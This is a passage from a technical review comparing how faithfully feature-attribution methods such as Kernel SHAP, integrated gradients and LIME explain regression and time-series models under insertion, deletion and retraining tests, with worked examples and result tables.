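A mismatch in reference points may also explain SHAP's poor insertion scores in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. The study replaced masked features with values from a standard normal distribution, while SHAP took its missing values from the training data. SHAP's average insertion score was 0.546, below the random control's 0.584, although it beat the control on deletion (0.525 against 0.571, where lower is better). In the collision tests, where the two references matched, Kernel SHAP scored far above chance on both insertion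 and deletion. Those tests also used different models and data, so the mismatch is only one possible explanation.

Changing the reference point may have little effect on the score when the explainer and the test use the same one. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural networks that solve physical equations, and compares a zero baseline with the average of each input. Each baseline had its own explainer and its own reference values to check against. The choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to faithfulness on the two problems tested, but the paper warns that the maps from the two baselines may be uncorrelated. Two explanations can be about equally faithful and still look very different, because each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

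### Choosing a reference for a question

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference. A zero can mean "no gym" in one column and an impossible floor area in another. *OperatorSHAP* points out that in a model of fluid flowing through rock, zero permeability blocks the flow rather than indicating missing information.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends starting with a question that specifies the comparison. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the references should be essays that got an A−. Comparing it with every essay would mix in reasons why it didn't get a C.

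They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the applicant was compared with all applications, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applications, the same three features had attributions of 0.02 to 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. The second comparison is more useful to the applicant, because other rejected applications don't show what acceptance required.

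*Do not explain without context* (2021) makes a similar comparison for one credit applicant, using all applicants, only those who defaulted, or only those who repaid as the reference group. The importance of the variables depended on the group. The explanation based on those who repaid was closer to the one based on all applicants, because most applicants in the data had repaid.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a regression model of California house prices. Using random houses, cluster centres or the full training set as the reference gave very similar Shapley values. References generated to have the lowest price in the data gave quite different values, nearly all positive. Those values show what makes a house worth more than the cheapest one, so they can't be used to explain why it costs less than its neighbours.

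The following choices seem reasonable for the housing model:

| Question | Reference | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this house cost more than that one? | The other house | The answer may not apply to any other pair |
| Why does it cost more than similar houses? | Several similar houses with lower predictions | Features that all the houses share get no credit |
| Why does it cost more than usual? | A representative sample of real houses | Opposite effects can cancel in the average |
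| What do its extras add to a basic house? | A realistic basic house | The result depends on what counts as basic |

For the third question, explaining the house against each reference separately and averaging the attributions is better than using one average house. The average house may have 0.4 of a gym, and the model's prediction for it can differ from the average prediction. Merrick and Taly prove that averaging the separate Shapley values gives the same result as Kernel SHAP with the whole sample as its background.

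The separate values are worth keeping, because their average can be small even when a feature has a strong effect. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day was the most important feature in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. A small sample of references can also give a misleading estimate. With 100 references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15.

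A benchmark of attribution methods has no single user whose question can determine which reference point to use. Researchers could instead choose several policies for setting the reference point before seeing any scores, and publish a separate table for each, with its own random control. They should also state which methods received the reference point, since a method with a built-in reference can do well when the test uses the same one.

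## Do later regression studies agree?

Later studies mostly agree with Hama and colleagues about the best and worst methods, but not about LIME. In 2026, Murphy and Shrestha tested four of the same six methods on three other tables. Kernel SHAP again scored highest, IG was close behind on two of the three, and the plain gradient was near or below chance. LIME did no better than the plain gradient, though it had come close to the leaders under the counterfactual policy in the earlier study.

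### Bikes, houses and wine

The three tables cover hourly bike rentals (12 predictors), California house values (8) and wine quality (11). For each one, Murphy and Shrestha trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 64 units, much smaller than the networks for the Bangalore houses and the collisions. They report using 1,000 held-out points per table, but they held out only a tenth of the 6,497 wines, or about 650.

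Their score is directional insertion, which is the combined score divided by the number of predictors. They standardised the target variable, so a score of 1 means that the curve for the descending order is on average one standard deviation above the curve for the ascending order. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | Bikes | California | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.010 ± 0.044 | 2.348 ± 0.083 | 1.505 ± 0.068 |
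| Reveal-IG | 0.973 ± 0.046 | 2.183 ± 0.088 | 1.438 ± 0.065 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.819 ± 0.044 | 2.229 ± 0.081 | 1.371 ± 0.065 |
| Feature ablation | 0.881 ± 0.043 | 2.037 ± 0.086 | 1.220 ± 0.062 |
| Expected gradients | 0.636 ± 0.050 | 2.125 ± 0.084 | 1.116 ± 0.064 |
| Plain gradient | 0.098 ± 0.049 | 0.017 ± 0.070 | −0.587 ± 0.065 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.131 ± 0.049 | −0.393 ± 0.043 | −0.660 ± 0.069 |
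| LIME | 0.082 ± 0.039 | −0.677 ± 0.039 | −0.657 ± 0.056 |

Feature ablation changes one predictor at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. It misses most interactions but still achieves 81 to 87 per cent of Kernel SHAP's score. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over references drawn at random from the training data, instead of using a single reference.

The intervals for Kernel SHAP and IG are far apart on the bike data, barely separate on the wine data and overlapping on the California housing data. A paired comparison like the one for the Bangalore houses would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one. Kernel SHAP has a clear lead over Reveal-IG (Murphy and Shrestha's own method) only on the California data.

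The choice of reference may have given IG a slight advantage. IG used the training mean as its reference, and Murphy and Shrestha presumably filled in missing predictors with the same mean here, as they did in their other tests. Kernel SHAP took its missing values from 50 background points and still scored higher than IG.

Dividing each score by Kernel SHAP's makes the two studies easier to compare. The first four rows use the combined scores of Hama and colleagues:

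| Data | IG | LIME | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore houses | 95% | 85% | −18% |
| Collisions, counterfactual policy | 98% | 94% | −3% |
| Collisions, one-to-one policy | 93% | 90% | −9% |
| Collisions, average policy | 91% | 43% | 2% |
| Bikes | 81% | 8% | 10% |
| California houses | 95% | −29% | 1% |
| Wine | 91% | −44% | −39% |

### How can a ranking do worse than chance?

The plain gradient's errors can cancel over many targets, as they would in a linear model, but the wine score of −0.587 is too far below zero for that explanation alone. Diminishing returns could produce such a score. Take the model

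f = 10a − a² + 4b

with a reference of a = 3, and suppose that b has its reference value at every target, so only a has an effect. The slope in b is always 4.

- At a = 1, the slope in a is 8, so the gradient ranks a first. But moving a from 3 to 1 lowers the prediction by 12. The directional insertion score is −6.
- At a = 5, the slope in a is 0, so the gradient ranks a last. But moving a from 3 to 5 raises the prediction by 4. The score is −2.

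The gradient is wrong on both sides of the reference because the curve is steepest where a is low. A predictor with accelerating returns would push the score above zero instead.

SmoothGrad does better when the signs of the attributions are ignored. When Murphy and Shrestha replaced the top 20 per cent of predictors by magnitude in the California data, SmoothGrad's choices changed the prediction most on average (1.399, against 1.018 for Kernel SHAP), despite its negative score for directional insertion. With only eight predictors, though, the top 20 per cent is one or two of them, so this tests which predictor comes first rather than the whole ranking.

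### Reveal-IG and the bike data

IG trails Kernel SHAP most on the bike data, the only one of the three tables with binary predictors, such as whether the day is a holiday. Casting could explain this, as could interactions between the hour and the type of day. To explain a prediction for 11 p.m., IG starts at the average hour, around midday, and passes through the evening rush. If working days are much busier than other days at 5 p.m. but not at midday or 11 p.m., IG can credit "working day" with an effect that is absent at both ends of the path.

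Murphy and Shrestha demonstrate this kind of error with a function of two variables that is flat apart from one bump. They keep the target fixed and move the bump in a circle around the starting point of the path. IG's attributions change sharply when the bump crosses the path, even though the bump is still far from the target, an effect they call a shadow.

Reveal-IG reduces the effect by averaging predictions over many inputs at each stage of the path. For each predictor, it draws values z from the training data with probability proportional to

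p(z) × exp(−(z − x)²/τ)

where p(z) is how common the value is and x is the target's value. Lowering τ along the path gradually concentrates the draws on x. A predictor's attribution is the part of the change in the average prediction that comes from narrowing its own distribution. The method lowers τ at a separate rate for each predictor, so that they all lose uncertainty in step. It doesn't need the model's gradients and could therefore explain decision trees, but the regression experiments used only neural networks. It also draws each predictor independently, so it can still create unrealistic combinations, such as a snowy day in a heatwave.

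On the bikes, Reveal-IG recovers most of the gap between IG and Kernel SHAP. On the California houses, it scores slightly below IG.

### What happened to LIME?

Murphy and Shrestha don't discuss LIME's poor scores. They may have run it in the local-slope form, which ignores the reference, whereas Hama and colleagues gave LIME a reference point. If so, LIME should fail in much the same way as SmoothGrad, because both would estimate an average slope around the target. The two methods' scores are almost identical on the wines (−0.657 and −0.660) and close on the bikes (0.082 and 0.131). They are further apart on the California houses (−0.677 and −0.393), possibly because the methods averaged over different distances.

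The paper's description of its settings suggests otherwise. It says that the baselines ran with their default settings except where noted, and the only setting it notes for LIME is the use of 1,000 samples. By default, the lime package sorts continuous predictors into bins, which should usually give the right signs in this test. For example, if rentals rise with temperature, temperature gets a positive attribution on a hot day, which falls in the top bin, and a negative one on a cold day. Both signs are correct relative to an average day. It's hard to see how this form of LIME could score near or below zero on all three tables.

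Other explanations fit less well:

- **Too few samples.** One thousand samples should be plenty for 12 predictors. LIME's attributions were also the most stable of any method on the bikes when Murphy and Shrestha moved the inputs slightly, which would be surprising if they were mostly noise.
- **Reversed signs.** Correcting a sign error would turn the California score into +0.677, still less than a third of Kernel SHAP's, and the bike score would still be close to zero.
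- **An average reference.** LIME also did badly on the collisions under the average policy, with a deletion ABC of only 1.420. But its combined score there was still 43 per cent of Kernel SHAP's.

The local-slope form is the most likely cause, but it doesn't explain everything. When the model kept only the top 20 per cent of predictors by magnitude, those chosen by LIME preserved the prediction less well than those chosen by the plain gradient on all three tables. Murphy and Shrestha have released their code, so someone could run LIME in each form on the same networks to show how much the form affects the scores. Until then, these scores are weak evidence against the on/off form that Hama and colleagues probably used.

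### Kernel SHAP is fast when there are few predictors

On the bike data, Kernel SHAP and LIME were about as fast as IG, at 1 to 3 milliseconds per explanation, so IG loses its main advantage over Kernel SHAP, speed, on a table this small. Murphy and Shrestha gave Kernel SHAP 512 samples, which is enough to cover all 256 subsets of the eight predictors in the California housing data.

With a dozen predictors and a small network, there is little reason to accept IG's lower score to save time. Reveal-IG is much harder to justify on these data because it takes several hundred times as long as Kernel SHAP and doesn't beat it on directional insertion.

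Shapley values can also take little compute for larger tables if no interaction involves more than two predictors. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that averaging over one order and its reverse then gives exact values. Each predictor in a pair comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders. It receives the whole interaction in that order and none in the other, so its average includes half.

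The earlier house example with an interaction of +3 between area and bedrooms shows how this works:

| Predictor | Effect in the order area, bedrooms, amenity | Effect in the reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Bedrooms | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Amenity | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values. An insertion test and a deletion test run the model on these two orders, so their 2n predictions are enough to compute the Shapley values of any model with only pairwise interactions, whichever ranking the tests use. If the model has interactions among three or more features, the averages only estimate the Shapley values, and averaging over more pairs of orders improves the estimate.

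### A weather model with 4.8 million inputs

At the other extreme, *GNN-VIEW*, published in October 2026, studies a weather network that predicts the state of the atmosphere from two earlier states, which together contain about 4.8 million numbers. These numbers form 166 fields, each of which is one variable at one time across the globe. The deletion tests replace each deleted value with its training mean and score the absolute change in the prediction.

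One experiment deletes single values, and another deletes whole fields. Both include a random control, and the first also has a control that deletes the fields with the largest inputs first. The extra control matters because an attribution method could beat a random ordering just by picking out unusual weather, whether or not the model used it. A third experiment deletes each field alone and correlates the change in the prediction with the field's share of the attributions.

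The network also has a shortcut that copies the predicted variable's previous value at the same location directly to the output. Deleting that value would make any ranking that puts it first look good, so the researchers never delete it.

They ran the tests on 50 random predictions, on 50 with especially large errors, and on forecasts of temperature and rainfall during Hurricane Laura in 2020. IG identified the fields that changed the predictions, and the size of the inputs didn't account for its success. Input times gradient also did well. Its success fits the collision results under the average policy, because this test also replaces deleted values with the method's implicit reference, a standardised value of zero. Input times gradient might do much worse if deleted values were replaced with those from another real weather state.

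IG also needed very little computation. With four points on the path, its attributions added up to 96 per cent of the change in the prediction for the median high-error target, whereas Hama and colleagues used 500 points. The tests don't include Kernel SHAP or LIME, so they can't show whether a slower method would have done better.

### Forecasts and heart rates

Most other recent comparisons concern time series, and many measure the model's error instead of its prediction. Zhao and colleagues delete inputs to models that forecast temperature and exchange rates, and record how much the squared error grows. Even a linear forecaster has interactions on this measure, because squaring the error multiplies the effects of different inputs together. An input with a large effect can also have a negative attribution if it made the forecast worse.

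They find that Shapley rankings do better than rankings based on changing one input at a time when inputs carry overlapping information. If two inputs are nearly identical, removing only one may barely change the prediction, so both can rank too low. This is a reason to be cautious about feature ablation, even though it scored fairly well on the bike and housing data.

Two other 2026 papers also propose new methods. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports that removing its method's top-ranked inputs raises error the most on all four of its time-series datasets. *NVExplain* reports a similar lead for its method on three forecasting datasets, but on the paper's other measure IG does best for flu data, with a pass rate of 76.1 per cent against 67.1 for the new method. Each method's proposers chose both the competitors and the test, so these results provide little evidence about how the older methods rank.

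How the inputs are defined can matter as much as the attribution method. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) explains a network that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Deleting the top 3 per cent of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3 per cent of time points changed it by 10. But a pulse is nearly periodic, so a few frequencies carry much of the signal, and deleting them changes the input more than deleting the same share of time points. The gap therefore doesn't show that one ranking is more accurate than the other.

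*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tests a network that forecasts grocery sales from 90 days of past sales and a binary record of promotions. On 30 randomly chosen series, a SHAP ranking beat random orderings by 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Both gaps are statistically significant, but they vary a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the SHAP ranking would do worse than a random ordering on about a fifth of series for deletion and a quarter for insertion. Kechyn also proposes a different attribution method that reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order, but the test appears to have used only the SHAP ranking.

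Of these later studies, only the bike and grocery sales studies clearly mix binary and continuous predictors. Murphy and Shrestha treat the binary predictors as ordinary numbers, and Kechyn compares SHAP only with random orderings. Neither study compares casting with interpolating or jumping, so the Bangalore housing results remain the strongest evidence that IG can handle a table of mostly binary predictors.

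## Does a high score mean the attribution is right?

An attribution can be wrong despite a high score. A high ABC shows that the prediction moved early when the test replaced the target's values with the reference's in the order the method ranked them. The attributions can still have the wrong sizes, and some of the hybrid points may be inputs that could never occur. The test also resembles the way some methods work, which may give those methods an advantage.

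### Attributions of the wrong size

The ABC depends only on the order of the predictors. In the earlier example, the true effects were +6, +1 and −4, but attributions of +2, +1 and −9 also got a perfect score. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) show the same problem with images in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They rescaled one attribution map so that it highlighted anything from a broad area to a small spot. The ranking of the pixels stayed the same, so the insertion and deletion scores didn't change.

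One remedy is to measure *deletion correlation* and *insertion correlation*. These follow the same steps as the ordinary tests, but compute the linear correlation between the attribution of each changed area and the resulting change in the output. For a ResNet50 classifier of bird photographs, RISE had the highest deletion correlation, at 0.57. The insertion correlations of all the methods were between −0.12 and 0.04, so the sizes of the attributions had almost no linear relationship to the changes in output.

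The same calculation works for regression. Here it is for the house example:

| Attributions of area, bedrooms, amenity | Insertion ABC | Insertion correlation | Sum (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, −4 (correct) | 10 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2, 1, −9 | 10 | 0.90 | −6 |
| 12, 2, −8 | 10 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 11, 1, −9 | 10 | 1.00 | 3 |

Correlation does not detect errors that multiply every attribution by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. Checking the sum detects most of these errors, but not the one in the last row. For an additive model, the average absolute difference between each attribution and the change at its step would detect them all.

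Interactions make any such measure harder to interpret, because the change in the prediction at each step depends on which features have already changed. With the earlier interaction of +3 between area and bedrooms, the exact Shapley values are 7.5, 2.5 and −4, while the steps of the insertion curve are 6, 4 and −4. The correlation between the two is 0.97 rather than 1, even though the Shapley values contain no error.

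### Inputs that could never occur

Gomez and colleagues also object that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. They compared a network's internal responses to 100 images, as the tests altered them, with its responses to 500 intact images. With 40 per cent of an image masked, the response was already far from those to intact images. Responses to blurred images stayed somewhat closer.

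Unfamiliar inputs can push predictions in a consistent direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but returns "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked. They correct this *missingness bias* by fitting a linear adjustment to the classifier's outputs, and also test the correction on tabular data, replacing missing values with averages.

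Such a bias matters less for comparing methods if it depends only on how many predictors have changed, because it then adds the same amount to every method's curve at each step and leaves the differences between methods unchanged. It is a problem when it depends on which predictors have changed, as in the collision pair with an insertion ABC above 150 GeV.

In tabular data, hybrid points can be logically impossible. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives examples such as people who graduated from high school before they were born, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. It also cites an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built a model that is unfair to real people but behaves fairly on synthetic inputs, so LIME and SHAP can make it look fair. An insertion test might not expose the deception, because it runs the model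 on the same kind of synthetic input.

Using a nearby reference, as in the counterfactual policy, makes the hybrids less extreme, but some are still impossible. For example, changing only an electron's transverse momentum, even slightly, breaks its exact relationship with the other momentum components.

### Methods that use only observed data

Cohort Shapley, mentioned earlier as a method that never uses hybrid points, works as follows:

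1. For each predictor, decide which real observations are similar to the target. For a binary predictor, this usually means having the same value. For the collisions, it meant being within 10 per cent of the predictor's range.
2. For each set of predictors, average the model's predictions over the observations that are similar to the target on every predictor in the set.
3. Compute Shapley values with these averages in place of the predictions at hybrid points.

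Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three binary predictors and the model f = x₁ − 2x₂. The target is (0, 0, 0), and all eight combinations are equally common. The average prediction is −0.5. Restricting the data to x₁ = 0 lowers the average to −1, and restricting it to x₂ = 0 instead raises it to 0.5. The attributions for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −0.5, 1 and 0, which add up to 0.5, the difference between the target's prediction of 0 and the overall average.

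If the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and never appears in the data, the attributions become −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The model doesn't use the third predictor, but that predictor now gets some credit because its value gives some information about the other two. Mase and colleagues consider this useful for studying fairness, since a model can disadvantage a racial group without having race as an input. But telling a loan applicant to change a predictor that the model ignores would be bad advice.

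Exact cohort Shapley requires an average for every set of predictors, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of predictors. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* replaces the division into similar and dissimilar observations with weights. An observation that differs from the target on m predictors gets weight (1 − α)ᵐ. At α = 0 every observation counts equally, and at α = 1 only those similar to the target on every predictor count. The method averages the slopes of the weighted mean prediction along the path from α = 0 to α = 1, as IG averages the slopes of a model. Its computing time grows only with the number of observations times the number of predictors.

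The researchers scored these methods on the collision data with two kinds of test. The *cohort test* tracks the average prediction as more predictors must be similar to the target. The *replacement test* is the ordinary test, run under the counterfactual policy.

| Method | Cohort test: insertion, deletion | Replacement test: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213, 9.176 | 5.807, 5.884 |
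| Gradient version of cohort Shapley | 9.726, 8.835 | 6.077, 6.176 |
| Weighting by distance from the target | 6.569, 5.866 | 8.759, 9.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.260, 2.192 | 18.289, 16.315 |
| Kernel SHAP | not run | 18.535, 16.752 |
| Random ordering | −0.461, 0.406 | −0.380, −0.268 |

The gradient version does only slightly worse than cohort Shapley on the cohort test and slightly better on the replacement test. The same gradient-based approximation beat sampled cohort Shapley values in the chemistry data.

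IG's low scores on the cohort test are partly due to the set-up. The researchers used IG to explain each target relative to every other collision separately, then averaged the scores, while the cohort test starts from the average of all collisions. A fairer comparison would average IG's attributions over the other collisions first, then score the resulting ranking.

Observed-data methods can also explain a model's errors. The error at a hybrid point is unknown because nobody has observed the true answer there, but cohort Shapley uses only the errors at real observations. Its insertion ABC for the collision model's errors was 1.239, compared with −0.023 for a random ordering.

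### Does the test favour Kernel SHAP?

The method that scores highest changes with the test. The tests' designers expected each kind of method to do best on its own kind of test, but had no proof that it must.

Kernel SHAP has an obvious advantage on the replacement test. On the collision data, it had already used the predictions at every point on the insertion and deletion curves. If the model has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, no other method can beat Kernel SHAP's exact Shapley values on the combined score.

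Whether this is unfair depends on the question. If someone wants to know how a predicted price changes as one house's values replace another's, the explanation should describe exactly the hybrid points, and a low score shows that a method has approximated the effects badly, perhaps because of casting or too few samples. But if the question is about a slightly larger floor area, or about real houses similar to the target, a better score for Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that it gives the better explanation.

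The results for IG and DeepLIFT also suggest that using the hybrid points isn't the main reason for a high score. Both methods use the same reference as the test but not the hybrid points, and still scored close to Kernel SHAP under the counterfactual policy. LIME, which probably did use hybrid points, scored lower.

Mase and colleagues argue that attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance, so no "bakeoff" between them can settle which definition is best. A high score can also result from optimisation, as with the image method Ra-NEM from Møller and colleagues. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly and then examines the network's hidden computation. A high insertion score shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the output along the tested sequence, but it doesn't show that the network reaches the output in the same way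 as before. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more extreme case from image classification, in which a "bizarrely incorrect" attribution called Fake-CAM outperforms leading methods on existing measures.

### Removing predictors and retraining

One way to make altered inputs familiar to a model is to retrain it on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hama and colleagues used it in the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, which compared Kernel SHAP and IG on the housing and collision data:

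1. Rank the predictors of each observation by their attributions, once with signs and once by absolute value.
2. Overwrite the top 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100 per cent of them. Continuous predictors get their training average and discrete ones their most common value.
3. Retrain the network with the same architecture and settings.
4. Measure its Huber loss on held-out data. This loss squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few very expensive houses don't dominate it.

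The standard errors are estimated from five replicates. A good ranking should make the loss rise steeply at first and then level off, but the loss rose almost in a straight line, and the signed order did nearly as well as the absolute order. On the housing data, IG's absolute order even beat Kernel SHAP's.

Hama and colleagues suggest that both methods may fail to identify the predictors that matter for this task, or that the remaining predictors may be able to replace the missing ones. The second explanation is plausible for the collisions, where half of the predictors are redundant. Redundancy should flatten the start of the curve and a good ranking should steepen it, so the two effects together could produce the straight line. For the houses, the choice of fill-in values may also contribute, because if most houses have no gym, "removing" the gym from a house without one changes nothing.

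A correct attribution can fail this test, because retraining measures how much information the remaining predictors contain about the true answer. Suppose a table lists floor area in both square metres and square feet, and the original model uses only the square metres column. A correct attribution gives that column all the credit. After the test overwrites the column, the retrained model uses square feet instead and loses no accuracy, so the attribution scores badly.

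### Tests with a known answer

Physics partly answers this question for the collision model, because a network that has learned the formula for the mass should ignore the particles' charges. Hama and colleagues checked the attributions of the charges but left the results out of their paper. A large attribution to a charge could mean that the method is wrong or that the network uses the charges. Flipping the charges and rerunning the model would help show which.

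The chemistry data offer a rougher check for regression. The model predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, a value calculated by adding up published contributions from the molecule's fragments. In one molecule, the published contribution of a nitrogen fragment is −0.3187. The gradient version of cohort Shapley also gave the corresponding feature a negative attribution, but it was only −0.0172. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the dataset compresses about 45,000 chemical features into 1,024 binary columns. The researchers treat the published values as a guide to signs and rough magnitudes.

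Synthetic data give more control, but a trained model may not have learned the rule that generated the data. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that known attributions are trustworthy only when the model is also built by hand, as in their benchmark XAI-Units. This suits regression well, because one can build a network that computes a chosen function exactly.

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover tabular data but use classifiers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on synthetic data with 20 features. In its linear dataset, 15 features are pure noise. The true attribution of each of the other five is the absolute value of its weight times its distance from the training average, divided by the sum of these values. The same formula would apply to linear regression. For the other two synthetic datasets, the "true" attributions come from applying input times gradient to the rule that generated the data.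 This favours methods of that type, including the paper's own, and the trained network may not follow the rule exactly.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measure the ground truth on the trained model, by removing one component of a synthetic input at a time and recording the change in the output. They report significant limitations in nine common methods. But this ground truth also depends on how attribution is defined. In the house example with an interaction of +3, changing one predictor at a time gives 6, 1 and −4. The exact Shapley values of 7.5, 2.5 and −4 would then count as partly wrong, although they are correct under the Shapley definition.

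In a hand-built additive model, the correct attribution is not in dispute, at least among methods that explain the same change from target to reference. When predictors interact, whoever designs the benchmark has to choose how to divide the credit between them before any attribution can be called correct.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what we can learn from an attribution about small changes to the target. Their theorems cover methods that, like IG and SHAP, are both complete (the attributions add up to the difference in prediction) and *linear* (in an additive model, each predictor's attribution depends only on its own term).

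Take two models that price a house by floor area alone, in millions of rupees:

| Floor area (square metres) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 (target) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 110 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 200 (reference) | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Every complete method gives floor area an attribution of +1.5 in both models, but a small increase in floor area lowers the predicted price in model A and raises it in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the class of models is flexible enough and the reference lies outside the small neighbourhood of interest. For any behaviour near the target and any attribution value, some model has both. In the worst case, a user who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether a small increase in the feature would raise the prediction.

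The insertion test measures the effect of replacing 100 square metres with 200, and +1.5 is the correct value for that effect in both models. The theorems rule out using a high ABC to justify claims about small changes, but they don't make it meaningless. They also don't cover the amenities in the housing data, because a predictor with only two values, such as whether there is a gym, can only switch from one to the other, which is the change the test makes.

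A worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. One of the five tabular datasets was a regression problem, predicting the age of abalone. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and IG were close to guessing when used to identify which features mattered and which direction of change raised the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME in its local-slope form did much better on some tabular tasks. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the ABC results, which is expected when the question concerns small changes.

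However, the experiment on direction may exaggerate the failure. It treats a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output, without considering which side of the reference the target is on. In a linear model with a slope of 2, a target one unit below the average has a SHAP value of −2, which wrongly suggests that raising the feature would lower the output. Dividing by the distance from the average, −1, gives the correct slope. This sign error may be why IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, since no target lies below the minimum. The theorems still hold, because they apply to every rule for interpreting the attributions.

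*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that giving attributions to groups of features can overcome that limit.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether slightly more floor area would raise a predicted price, one can enter a slightly larger floor area. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to detect a change of at least 0.01 when one predictor moves by up to 0.05. Their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting it with five random trials. When ten predictors change together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials.
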